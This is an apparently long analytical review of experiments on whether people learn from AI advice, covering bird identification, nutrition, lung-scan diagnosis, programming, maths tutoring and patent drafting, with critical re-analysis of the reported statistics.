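In the baseline group, people with higher learning scores followed the AI less, and weak evidence suggests they also rejected more of its good corrections. In the group that saw examples, people who learned more followed the AI just as often overall as people who learned less, and more often when it could correct them. If both patterns are real, whether learning makes people under-rely on an AI depends on how the AI presents its advice.

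Schemmer and colleagues attribute the baseline pattern to the participants with low learning scores. With nothing to learn from, some participants learned nothing or even forgot the tutorial, and followed the AI blindly, which is known as automation bias. Someone who copies every answer accepts all the good corrections, so RAIR is perfect, and accepts all the errors too, so RSR is zero. On this reading, people with higher learning scores had lower RAIR because they copied less, rather than because learning did harm.

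This explanation fits all the baseline figures, but so does false confidence. A person who has decided that the birds are now easy will reject good and bad advice alike, which also raises RSR and lowers both RAIR and reliance. The two explanations differ in what participants believed about their own ability, but the experimenters did not measure perceived learning or competence.

Learning about the AI could also have produced the pattern. Participants who knew the birds could more easily notice how often the AI was wrong. They may then have trusted it less on the cases they found hard, including those where it was right. That would be a sensible response to unreliable advice and would have little to do with feeling competent.

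The figures are also less certain than they look in the table. The experimenters had not planned this analysis, each group had fewer than 50 people, and both RAIR results are borderline. The two models differed (p = 0.02), but the test compared them as a whole, so the difference can't be attributed to RAIR specifically. The RSR results also fit poorly with the main finding. The link between learning and rejecting wrong advice was clear only in the group that, on average, had learned nothing, while in the group that did learn, it was half the size and not significant.

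### Whether learning came first

The experimenters assigned the examples at random, but they could not control which participants learned. Participants who improved may have differed from the rest in effort, eyesight or interest in birds, and any of these could affect how they used the advice.

The path model treats learning as a cause of reliance, and Schemmer and colleagues suggest that a lack of learning led to blind following. But the second test came after all 16 decisions with the AI, so reliance could just as well have affected learning. A participant who studied every bird before judging the advice got 16 rounds of practice, while one who clicked through and copied the advice got almost none.

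An experimenter could separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of feeling knowledgeable by varying each independently. Half the participants would get a lesson on the four birds before they used the AI, and the other half would get a lesson on something irrelevant. Within each half, the experimenter would tell some people that they had scored well, whatever their real score.

As in other experiments of this kind, participants could not stop using the AI, so none of them could give it up and then miss evidence that it was right. The session was also short, so participants had little time to grow confident.

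### Advice that was wrong half the time

The network was 88% accurate on its own, but the experimenters showed participants a selection of cases on which it was 50% accurate. In the first test, participants had identified 53% to 57% of the birds correctly without help. The test photographs may have been easier than the ones the AI got wrong, but the novices were about as accurate as the advice they saw, so following it less often was not obviously a mistake.

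To estimate how much this matters, we can assume that each extra image of learning really raises RSR by 8 points and lowers RAIR by 6, as in the baseline group, and that a person's first answer is right half the time, whatever the AI's answer.

| | AI right on 8 of 16 | AI right on 14 of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Person first right, AI wrong | 4 cases | 1 case |
| Gain from rejecting more bad advice | 4 × 0.08 = 0.32 | 1 × 0.08 = 0.08 |
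| Person first wrong, AI right | 4 cases | 7 cases |
| Loss from rejecting more good advice | 4 × 0.06 = 0.24 | 7 × 0.06 = 0.42 |
| Net effect on correct decisions | +0.08 | −0.34 |

The same change in behaviour has little net effect on accuracy in the experiment but lowers it when the AI performs at its normal level. People might behave differently with an AI that was usually right, so the bird experiment cannot show how learning affects the accuracy of a team with a good AI, even if all its coefficients are correct.

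### Related experiments since 2023

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly. Several studies, some by members of the same group, test parts of it.

The closest study on reliance, by an independent team, is *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024), in which 274 people identified 12 birds with an AI that got 7 of them right. One group saw the AI's answer with similar photographs from its training data. This group had a higher RAIR than people who saw only the answer (49.0% against 41.1%) but a lower RSR (79.3% against 88.8%). Final accuracy was almost the same, at 65% and 67%. The difference in RSR was significant once the researchers included a group that saw examples with highlighted features.

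In this study, examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. One likely reason is that the example photographs had no labels, which Casolin and colleagues left off so that examples would not give people more information than highlighted features did. An unlabelled picture of a similar bird makes the AI's answer look plausible but doesn't identify the bird. The comparison is imperfect because participants could also see a reference photograph of each species throughout. The study did not test learning.

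Knowledge may not protect people from misleading examples. In Casolin and colleagues' study, reliance differed between explanation styles only among the more able participants. They also cite *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023), a bird-identification study with 136 people, in which experts were more susceptible than novices to wrong advice when the example images matched it.

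Examples did better in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), which used income predictions and short biographies. They helped people accept correct advice without making them less accurate when the AI was wrong, and people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Feature-based explanations did not have this effect. Whether examples improve reliance evidently depends on the task and on what the examples show.

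The finding that people learn from labelled examples has stronger support. In *Transferring Domain Knowledge with (X)AI-Based Learning Systems* (2024), Spitzer, Kühl and colleagues taught 249 novices to spot cancer on mammograms. In each of ten rounds, participants saw one correctly labelled image with cancer and one without, and then classified four new images alone. One group's training images also had highlights showing where the AI had found signs of cancer. By the last round, the group trained with highlights classified 84.7% of images correctly and the group without them 82.4%, and both had improved significantly. The highlights added little (p = 0.077), so most of the learning probably came from the labelled images. But the study used hand-picked clear cases, and participants had no advice to accept or reject.

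A later experiment casts doubt on the idea that people learn almost nothing from an AI's answers alone. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) had 160 people classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, and tested them without AI before and after. People who saw only the AI's answers improved by 13.8 percentage points, while a control group that practised without AI got 2.9 points worse. People who were also given correct explanations in words improved by 13.7 points, no more than those who saw only answers.

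The advice probably explains why the results differed from those of the bird experiment. The AI in the buildings study was right every time, so each answer worked as a correct label. Participants could also look up a written description of each style. In the bird experiment, half the answers were wrong, and people had no way of knowing which. The hand-picked errors, more than the lack of examples, may therefore have kept the baseline group from learning. A novice working with an AI that is right 88% of the time might learn a fair amount from its answers alone.

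People in the buildings study also turned down good advice. Copying the AI would have given them a perfect score on the main task, but those who saw only its answers got 88% right. They rejected correct advice in about one case in eight while they were still learning to tell the styles apart. Spitzer and colleagues did not test whether the people who learned most also rejected correct advice most often.

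## Learning from the advice of predictive AI

In the bird experiment, people who saw only the AI's answers learned nothing, and half of those answers were wrong. People in the buildings study learned a good deal from answers that were always right. Accuracy matters, but it can't fully explain the difference. In a set of experiments on nutrition, people learned no more from the recommendations of an AI that was always right than from being told whether their own answers were right. Medical trainees learned from an AI that was wrong on one lung scan in six.

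In all these experiments the AI's advice was a prediction, meaning that it put a case into a category or estimated a probability. The type of AI varied, and the buildings study used GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model.

### What a person needs in order to learn from advice

He et al. compare the learner to a machine-learning system, which learns how inputs relate to their correct labels by seeing many examples of both. A person could learn from AI advice in the same way if four conditions hold.

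To learn from an AI's advice, a person has to see the case it is about. A trainee can relate the AI's verdict to the scan only if they see the scan too. Similarly, a programmer who types a one-line request and gets back a finished program has nothing to relate it to.

The relevant features also have to be visible, because beginners don't yet know which ones matter. The label has to be reliable, though not necessarily perfect.

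Finally, the person has to make the effort to connect the features with the label. An interface can supply the case, the features and the label, but it can only encourage this effort. Suppose the AI outlines a nodule with spiky edges and puts the chance of cancer at 85%. A novice who looks at the edges to work out why the figure is so high can use what they notice on the next scan. If they just enter "malignant" and move on, their decision is equally good, but they learn nothing from the case.

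### The nutrition experiments

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports experiments in which the main uncertainty was how much effort participants would make. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on a single fact, such as avocados being high in fat.

Each participant answered three questions on each of eight such facts, in mixed order. The first question on a fact tested what the participant already knew, the second came with one of the kinds of help under study, and the third tested what the participant had learned. Participants received every kind of help in their experiment, each on different facts.

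Two kinds of help involved no AI. With minimal feedback, people answered and then saw "Correct" or "Not quite". With explanation feedback, they also saw a sentence giving the relevant fact. The AI was a simulated "Meal Assistant" that the instructions described as right most of the time, but it was always right. People who had its help did not see afterwards whether their answer was correct.

The learning score is the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved between the first test and the last:

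learning = (last − first) ÷ (1 − first), if the score rose

learning = (last − first) ÷ first, if the score fell

Someone who went from 50% to 75% would score 0.5. The averages were as follows.

| How the AI helped | People | With the AI | Minimal feedback | Explanation feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation before the decision | 251 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Recommendation and explanation after a first decision | 268 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
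| Explanation without a recommendation | 221 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three AI designs improved the decisions people made with help. On those questions, the same kind of score was between 0.34 and 0.42 with the AI and below 0.18 without it. But people learned more than they did from minimal feedback only when the AI gave an explanation and left the choice to them. An experimenter who measured only assisted decisions would have judged all three designs successful.

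The poor result for deciding first is surprising, because organisational learning theory suggests that people should learn more when they make their own attempt and then compare it with an example. Participants did use the advice, since their final answers were better than their first ones. They also learned a lot from the explanation feedback, which used the same sentences as the AI and came after their own attempt.

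Gajos and Mamykina offer several possible reasons. People may give less weight to information from an AI than to the same information from a human expert. They may read a verdict on their answer more closely than an optional second opinion. Or they may have accepted or rejected the recommendation without thinking about the reason for it. The warning that the Meal Assistant could be wrong may also have contributed, because it left people without a confirmed answer to connect the explanation with.

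When the AI gave only an explanation, nobody could skip it. People told that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates still had to work out which meal contained milk before they could choose. Gajos and Mamykina repeated this experiment with about 300 new volunteers and found every significant difference again. People who said they enjoy thinking hard learned more from the bare explanations than people who don't (0.388 against 0.255), though the two groups learned about equally from either kind of feedback. This is the study's most direct evidence that people learned more because they put in more effort.

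The AI was always right, which strengthens the finding that people did not learn from its recommendations, because they failed to learn even under ideal conditions. But the perfect record also weakens the case for giving explanations alone, since nobody knows how people would cope if some explanations were wrong and they had no recommendation to make them suspicious.

The comparison with minimal feedback also needs some care, because that feedback gave people the right answer in every case. There were only two meals to choose from, so "Not quite" meant the other one was right. Gajos and Mamykina treat minimal feedback as a low bar because an earlier study with the same task found that people learned no more from it than from no feedback.

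A later experiment suggests that people can learn while the recommendation stays on the screen, if the explanation addresses their likely mistake. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked 628 people to pick the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Unaided people choose correctly about 30% of the time, and the simulated AI was right 71.4% of the time. After 14 cases, people who had worked without AI scored 32% on a new unaided test, adjusted for their starting level. Those who had seen the AI's choice with ordinary reasons for it scored 39%, which was not significantly better after correction for multiple comparisons. Those who had seen why the AI's choice was better than the one a layperson would probably make scored 47%, significantly better than either other group.

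### The lung-scan experiments

A study by He and colleagues involved 576 medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China, none of whom had experience reading scans. They all attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases. Each trainee then diagnosed 30 chest scans as benign or malignant and rated their confidence in every diagnosis.

The AI was a commercial system trained on more than 40,000 patient cases with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. It outlined the nodule in green and displayed a percentage chance of malignancy and seven measured features, such as volume, density and location. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans. The trainees knew that it could be wrong, but not on which scans. The true diagnoses came from tissue removed in surgery or, for benign nodules, from three years without significant change.

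In Study 1, the researchers randomly divided 336 trainees into four equal groups. One group had the AI only in the workshop, one only during diagnosis, one in both phases and one in neither. AI in the workshop raised later unaided accuracy from 67.8% to 71.0%, about one more correct scan in 30. Trainees who had the AI only during diagnosis reached 75.5%, and those who had it in both phases reached 81.3%.

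The rise in accuracy from 67.8% to 71.0% may not mean that trainees learned to tell benign scans from malignant ones. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out, about another diagnostic study, that accuracy can also change because people become more or less willing to give a particular answer. The published averages imply that trainees who never had the AI found 11.8 of the 15 cancers and raised 6.5 false alarms, while those who had it in the workshop found 11.2 and raised 4.9. The trainees who had the AI had therefore become more reluctant to diagnose cancer.

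A signal-detection calculation can separate this reluctance from skill at telling the two kinds of scan apart. By that calculation, using the group averages, the reluctance accounts for less than 1 percentage point of the 3.2-point gain, so most of the gain looks like real learning. The small drop in cancers found was not statistically significant, but it would matter in a clinic, where a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. The drop was larger, to 10.6 cancers, and statistically significant among trainees who had the AI only during diagnosis.

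Study 2 tested whether people also learn from advice they receive while doing the job. A group of 80 trainees had no AI in the workshop, full AI assistance on the first 15 scans, and none on the last 15. On those last scans they scored 87.7%, compared with 77.8% for a group that never had the AI. They found more cancers and made fewer false diagnoses of cancer, so a change in how readily they said "malignant" can't explain the result. These trainees learned a great deal from an AI that, like the Meal Assistant, gave a complete answer on every case.

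A third group had a reduced version of the AI, in the workshop only, that showed the outline and the percentage but not the seven measurements. They scored 82.4% on the last 15 scans, again without help. He and colleagues infer that the trainees had developed their own understanding from labelled examples rather than simply adopting a list of criteria from the AI. The paper describes this effect as smaller than that of the full display in Study 1, but it reports accuracy gains of 4.7 points for the reduced display and 3.2 for the full one. These figures come from different sets of scans, so they do not show that the reduced display was better. Still, the measurements do not seem to have been essential.

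Trainees without AI scored ten points higher on the last 15 scans of Study 2 than their counterparts did on all 30 scans of Study 1. The last scans may have been easier, or the trainees may have improved through practice. Comparisons within Study 2 are still valid, but the 9.9-point gain from AI during diagnosis cannot be compared with the 3.2-point gain from AI in the workshop.

### Confidence after learning with AI

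He and colleagues converted the confidence ratings to a scale from 50% to 100% and measured the gap between each trainee's average confidence and actual accuracy. In Study 1, the average gap was 13.6 points for trainees who never had the AI, 10.2 for those who had it in the workshop, 7.6 for those who had it during diagnosis, and 6.2 for those who had it in both. On the last 15 scans of Study 2, it was 9.3 points for trainees without AI and 6.6 for those who had AI assistance on the first 15.

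These results are some evidence against the worry that learning with an AI makes people overrate themselves, but not strong evidence, because the measure treats underconfidence and overconfidence the same. If the trainees were overconfident at first, the gap between their confidence and accuracy would shrink whenever accuracy rose and confidence did not change. AI in the workshop raised accuracy by 3.2 points and narrowed the gap by 3.4, about what one would expect if confidence had hardly changed. In the reduced-information group, accuracy rose but the gap did not narrow (9.6 points), so those trainees' confidence may have risen as much as their accuracy.

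### How learning changed the use of advice

Two of the groups in Study 1 had access to the AI during diagnosis, but only one of them had also had access in the workshop. Comparing them shows how training with the AI affected later use of its advice. Trainees saw the scan and the advice together, so they gave no first answers from which to calculate RSR or RAIR. Instead, He and colleagues counted how often a trainee's diagnosis differed from the AI's.

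| | AI right (25 scans) | AI wrong (5 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the workshop | 22.8% departed | 66.7% departed |
| AI in the workshop | 15.5% departed | 65.5% departed |

Training with the AI made people more willing to accept its right verdicts but did not change their resistance to its wrong ones. In the bird experiment, by contrast, people with higher learning scores kept more of their right answers when the advice was wrong, but on the whole did not accept more of the good corrections.

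He and colleagues also report that trainees who had the AI in the workshop were better at rejecting wrong advice, but this result appears only if the AI is counted as diagnosing cancer at a probability of 95% or more. Under this rule the number of AI errors rises from 5 to 13, and at least eight of the 13 are cancers to which the AI had given a probability between 50% and 95%. A trainee who saw "80%" on such a scan and answered "malignant" would count as having overruled the AI, despite agreeing with it. The result at the ordinary cut-off of 50% is therefore the better guide.

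The workshop seems to have taught people about scans, rather than just making them trust the AI more. Greater trust alone should also have made them accept more of the AI's errors, and it apparently did not. The evidence is thin, because there were only five errors to accept and the statistical test treated repeated diagnoses by the same person as independent.

Nobody in this comparison seems to have learned so much that they gave up useful advice. But the better-trained group overruled the AI on about four of the 25 scans it got right, and corrected it on about three of the five it got wrong. Their accuracy was therefore 81.3%, slightly below the 83.3% they would have reached by copying every AI verdict.

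### Whether people who learn from the same AI make the same mistakes

Hospitals often ask several doctors to look at a difficult scan. The benefit depends on whether they make different mistakes. If three doctors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote will be right 78.4% of the time. If they always make mistakes on the same scans, the vote will be right 70% of the time, the same as one doctor alone.

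He and colleagues formed every possible committee of three within each group and calculated the majority verdict for each scan. The committees were simulated, so their members did not discuss the scans. The last column of the table gives the accuracy the committees would have had if their members' errors had been unrelated.

| Group | One person | Committee | If errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
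| **Study 1, all 30 scans** | | | |
| No AI | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| AI in the workshop | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| AI during diagnosis | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| AI in both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| **Study 2, last 15 scans, all unaided** | | | |
| No AI | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% |
| AI on the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| Reduced AI in the workshop | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% |

AI in the workshop made individuals more accurate, but they gained slightly less from voting in committees. A vote added 2.3 points to their accuracy, compared with 2.7 for trainees who never had the AI, and their committees fell further short of the accuracy expected if members' errors were unrelated. Everyone in the workshop had seen the same ten cases with the same outlines and percentages, which may have taught them to approach scans alike. Their committees were still better than those of the group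 without AI, so this drawback only partly offsets the benefit and is no reason to avoid such training.

The committees did best when trainees had AI during diagnosis. Committees of trainees who had it in both phases were right 88.8% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the AI alone. Voting therefore produced complementary team performance, which the trainees did not achieve individually because the average member was slightly less accurate than the AI.

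He and colleagues conclude that using the AI during diagnosis keeps people's mistakes varied, even after they lose access to it. This conclusion is doubtful for the unaided scans. It relies partly on an index that counts, for each of a person's mistakes, how many others in the group made the same one. On the last 15 scans of Study 2, the index was 31.9 for trainees who never had AI and 18.4 for those who had it on the first 15. But the index also falls when people make fewer mistakes, because fewer others will have made the same one.

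A rough correction is to divide the index by the value it would have if each group's mistakes were spread evenly over the scans. The corrected index is about 1.8 for the trainees without AI and 1.9 for those who had it earlier, so their mistakes were about equally concentrated on the same scans. In Study 1, the same correction leaves a clear difference, with about 1.8 for trainees without AI and 1.3 for those who still had it during diagnosis. The AI probably helped most of them with the scans that nearly everyone got wrong without it, so their remaining mistakes were more scattered.

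### Why people learned in one set of experiments and not in the other

He and colleagues attribute their result to two features of their setting. The trainees could still see the scan and had to make the diagnosis themselves, and they had good reason to try. The top 3% in each study won about US$29, roughly 40% of the minimum monthly stipend for a master's student in China, and trainee doctors also have a professional interest in cancer. The people in the nutrition experiments were mostly volunteers curious about their own score, or online workers who received a dollar, and few people have a similar interest in the fibre content of a meal.

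Motivation is plausibly part of the explanation, but neither team varied it, and people don't always need a large reward to learn. In the buildings study, Spitzer and colleagues paid online participants four pence per correct answer, and those who saw only the AI's answers still learned.

The difficulty of the task may also have mattered. In the nutrition task, the recommendation left nothing to decide, whereas a trainee who sees "60% malignant" next to a scan still has to look at the scan to make a decision. But this doesn't explain the buildings study either, in which the AI named the style outright.

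The number of examples fits the evidence better. The Meal Assistant helped with each fact once, and the typical participant in the first experiment finished all 24 questions in six minutes. The trainees saw 10 or 15 scans of just two kinds with the AI's verdict beside them, and the people in the buildings study saw four examples of each style. Someone who pays only moderate attention may pick up a pattern from repeated examples but miss a fact that comes up once. But a single exposure was enough for people who got explanation feedback, so repetition probably makes up for a lack of attention and isn't necessary.

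The two teams also measured different kinds of learning. In the nutrition experiments, people had to remember a fact and apply it to another pair of meals. In the lung-scan experiments, they had to recognise cancer in new scans. People have to consciously take in a fact about avocados to learn it, but they can get better at recognition without being able to say what they have learned.

Researchers would have to vary these differences within one task to find out which of them matters. For instance, the Meal Assistant could help some people with a fact once and others with the same fact five times. Until then, the safest conclusion is that people can learn when an AI gives them a complete answer, but that adding an explanation does not guarantee they will. Both teams tested people soon after they had used the AI, so the results don't show whether the knowledge lasts.

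### Learning from wrong labels

An AI's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to what people will learn from it. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025), 86 medical students diagnosed an invented disease from simulated tissue samples, each a square of dark and light cells. The students first learned that the more common colour determined the diagnosis, then practised applying this rule to 12 samples.

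Half of them then classified 60 samples with a simulated AI's verdict above each one, while the other half worked alone. The AI was right on 50 of the 60 (83%, as in the lung-scan experiments), and all ten of its errors were on samples in which 40% of the cells were dark. Both groups then classified new samples without help, and the students who had worked with the AI made more errors on that type of sample than those who had worked alone.

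The students could see all the evidence and knew the correct rule, but they still adopted the AI's mistake. Samples with a 40/60 split are hard to judge by eye, which may have made the AI's verdict tempting to accept, and nobody told the students whether they were right. According to Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, the same students were slightly more accurate on the cases where the AI had been correct. Because the AI made its ten errors consistently, the students could mistake them for a pattern, which would have been harder if the same errors had been scattered over many types of sample.

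Outcome feedback might have corrected this. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a later study by Cabitza and Vicente in which students' unaided accuracy depended on how they had received the AI's support, and particularly on whether they got feedback after each case. They add that the study's measure cannot distinguish better diagnosis from a greater willingness to give one of the answers.

### Learning from wrong explanations

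An AI can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Language models are prone to this because the explanation they write may not reflect how they reached the answer. In the buildings study, Spitzer and colleagues gave one group of 40 people correct answers with incorrect explanations. For example, the AI might correctly call a building Art Nouveau but justify this with features of another style. The explanations looked plausible because the features they mentioned were visible in the photograph.

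| What people saw | Later unaided accuracy | Gain since the first test | Quality of their own explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| Answers only | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| Answers with correct explanations | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
| Answers with incorrect explanations | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

The results in Spitzer and colleagues' paper do not support the claim in its abstract that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) repeats that claim. People who had seen incorrect explanations did not score significantly lower on the later test than people who had seen only answers (p = 0.36) or correct explanations (p = 0.085), and Spitzer and colleagues themselves say that the data do not support their hypothesis. The group with correct explanations had also started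 about seven points ahead of the group with incorrect ones, which accounts for most of the difference between their final scores.

The claim of impairment rests on comparing people's accuracy on cases they did with the AI and on later cases they did without it. Accuracy fell by 13.1 points more in the group with incorrect explanations than in the group that never had AI. The group that saw only answers also had a fall 12.9 points larger than in the group without AI, so the incorrect explanations can hardly have caused the difference. Most of the fall occurred because people no longer had the AI's advice, which had always been correct.

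Incorrect explanations did lower accuracy while people had the AI. Those who saw them got 86.0% of the buildings right, compared with 92.5% for those who saw correct ones. The advice was always right, so the incorrect explanations led people to reject it more often.

The incorrect explanations also damaged people's understanding. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions against the correct features. Its grades agreed well with those of two human graders. The group with incorrect explanations scored significantly lower than the group that saw only answers. It also scored slightly lower than the group without AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

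These people seem to have learned to recognise the styles from the reliable labels, but the explanations gave some of them a false idea of how they were doing it. An unaided test with six photographs would not reveal this misunderstanding. It would be more likely to show up when they see an unusual building or have to judge whether an AI's reasoning makes sense.

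## Learning while working with generative AI

The trainees in the lung-scan experiments got a verdict from the AI but still had to look at the scan. Generative AI can instead produce finished work, such as a running program, a solved equation or a drafted legal document. The person may never see the steps leading to the answer, and may hardly read the problem. In one experiment, participants could type "answer?" and get a correct solution to copy.

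People who ask generative AI for finished work often don't give their own answer first, so researchers judge their reliance on it by how much work they hand over and what they ask for.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. A random half had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete code for both tasks. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

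The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (d = 0.74, p = 0.01, where d is the difference in standard deviations). They were not significantly faster on average, although all of them finished the second task and four of the 26 programmers without AI did not. The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more.

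Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant.

| What people did with the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
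| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the AI repeatedly find and fix their bugs | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. The programmers without AI must have averaged about two thirds, so even the people who used AI thoughtfully seem to have learned only about as much as those without it. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so someone who already found the concepts easy may have been more inclined to ask about them.

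### Giving up on fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments on skills most adults already have. In the first, people recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, and then the sidebar disappeared without warning. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

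People who had lost the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more of them (20% against 11%). The difference in problems solved is probably exaggerated, because the experimenters excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could reach that threshold by copying. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group kept more of its weaker participants.

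The second experiment instead screened people with an unaided pretest. Among the 585 who remained, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the others solved 77% (d = −0.20, p = 0.02). The AI group skipped 10% and the others 7%, a difference that was no longer significant. A third experiment used reading comprehension, with 168 people after exclusions. Those who had lost the AI solved 76% and skipped 8%, while those who never had it solved 89% (d = −0.42) and skipped 1%.

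These results reflect effort as much as knowledge. Skipped problems count as unsolved, and the extra skipping could explain up to about half of the gap in each experiment. People with a reason to finish might have shown a smaller drop. But giving up also matters, because people who stop trying miss practice they would learn from.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI, and the few who reported not using the AI solved 89%. All of these groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but they weren't formed at random, and the pretest's three easy problems are a coarse measure of ability or motivation.

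### A tutor that gives hints

Randomly assigning students to different kinds of help gives better evidence. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics. Some used an ordinary GPT-4 chat assistant, others used a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the solution, and a third group practised without AI.

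The ordinary assistant raised scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the hint-giving tutor raised them by 127%. Students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary assistant scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Those who had used the tutor scored about the same as those who had practised without AI, so the hints largely prevented the harm but did not make students better at mathematics than ordinary practice did.

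### Undergraduates who learned more with AI

The ordinary chatbot did better in Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a randomised experiment with 211 undergraduates. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Students in half the computer labs could use any AI tool and were given ChatGPT, while the rest could use only traditional resources. All students had a link to an introductory text.

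Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test without it immediately afterwards than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. The gain is 0.27 standard deviations, or about a third of a question on a five-question test. A week later, they still led by 5.1 points, about 76% of the initial gain. Only 68% of the students allowed to use AI did so. If the initial gain came entirely from them, it was about 0.4 standard deviations per user.

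Some students broke the rules on the first test, more of them in the AI group, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain. The essays are also reassuring. Access to AI hardly changed the overall quality of the essays in the first session, but when everyone wrote a new essay unaided a week later, the students who had used AI wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question.

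Contractor and Reyes also used chat records to classify the AI users. About half (49%) had mostly asked the AI to explain things, and their higher test scores lasted the week. Another 32% had mostly asked it to write for them. Their first essays were better, but the advantage disappeared when they had to write alone.

Other studies have found gains too. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on job-application letters in which AI improved people's own later writing. People who only looked at an AI-written letter, without practising, then wrote as well as people who had practised with the AI tool. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a randomised trial in which law students who used AI early in the process performed better later, even without it.

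### Patent lawyers after three months

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. The claims in a patent application define what the patent protects, so a badly chosen word can lose the client some of that protection. Learning to write strong claims takes years of supervised practice.

Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, describes an experiment in which researchers randomly gave 90 patent lawyers an AI drafting tool from Google Labs, while 43 kept their usual software. The tool could rewrite selected sentences, add new ones, comment on a draft and find inconsistencies in it. The lawyers drafted part of a patent application from an inventor's notes after about ten days and again after about 90 days, and those with the tool could use it.

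At 90 days, the participants also had to correct a draft full of mistakes without AI, a task lawyers call redlining. It includes looking for words such as "must" and "essential", which can narrow a patent needlessly. Two attorneys from an outside firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used AI.

| Task | Lawyers without the tool | Lawyers with the tool | Difference in standard deviations |
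|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting at 10 days, tool allowed | 35 | 70 | +0.34 |
| Drafting at 90 days, tool allowed | 31 | 67 | +0.38 |
| Redlining at 90 days, no AI for anyone | 29 | 62 | +0.32 |
| – lawyers with 7 or more years' experience | 22 | 45 | +0.45 |
| – lawyers with less than 7 years' experience | 7 | 17 | No average gain |

The overall redlining figure comes from The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). Junior lawyers gained more than senior ones while they had the tool, but only the seniors did better on average without it. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that more juniors in the AI group got high scores and more got low ones. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor said that only lawyers with "foundational mental models" had improved their underlying skill.

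The juniors may still have learned something, because their scores were compared with those of juniors who had spent the same three months working without the tool, and both groups may have improved. The result for juniors is also very uncertain, because that comparison group had only seven people. A simple calculation gives a margin of error of nearly 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the juniors could have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained. The margin for the seniors is about 0.5, though statistical adjustments could narrow it.

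What the seniors learned is less clear than the headline suggests. The researchers had used AI to generate the flawed draft, and the lawyers with the tool had spent three months working on AI-written text. They may have gained domain knowledge that made them better judges of patents, or they may have learned about the AI and what it tends to get wrong. Testing them on a flawed draft written by a person would help to show which they learned.

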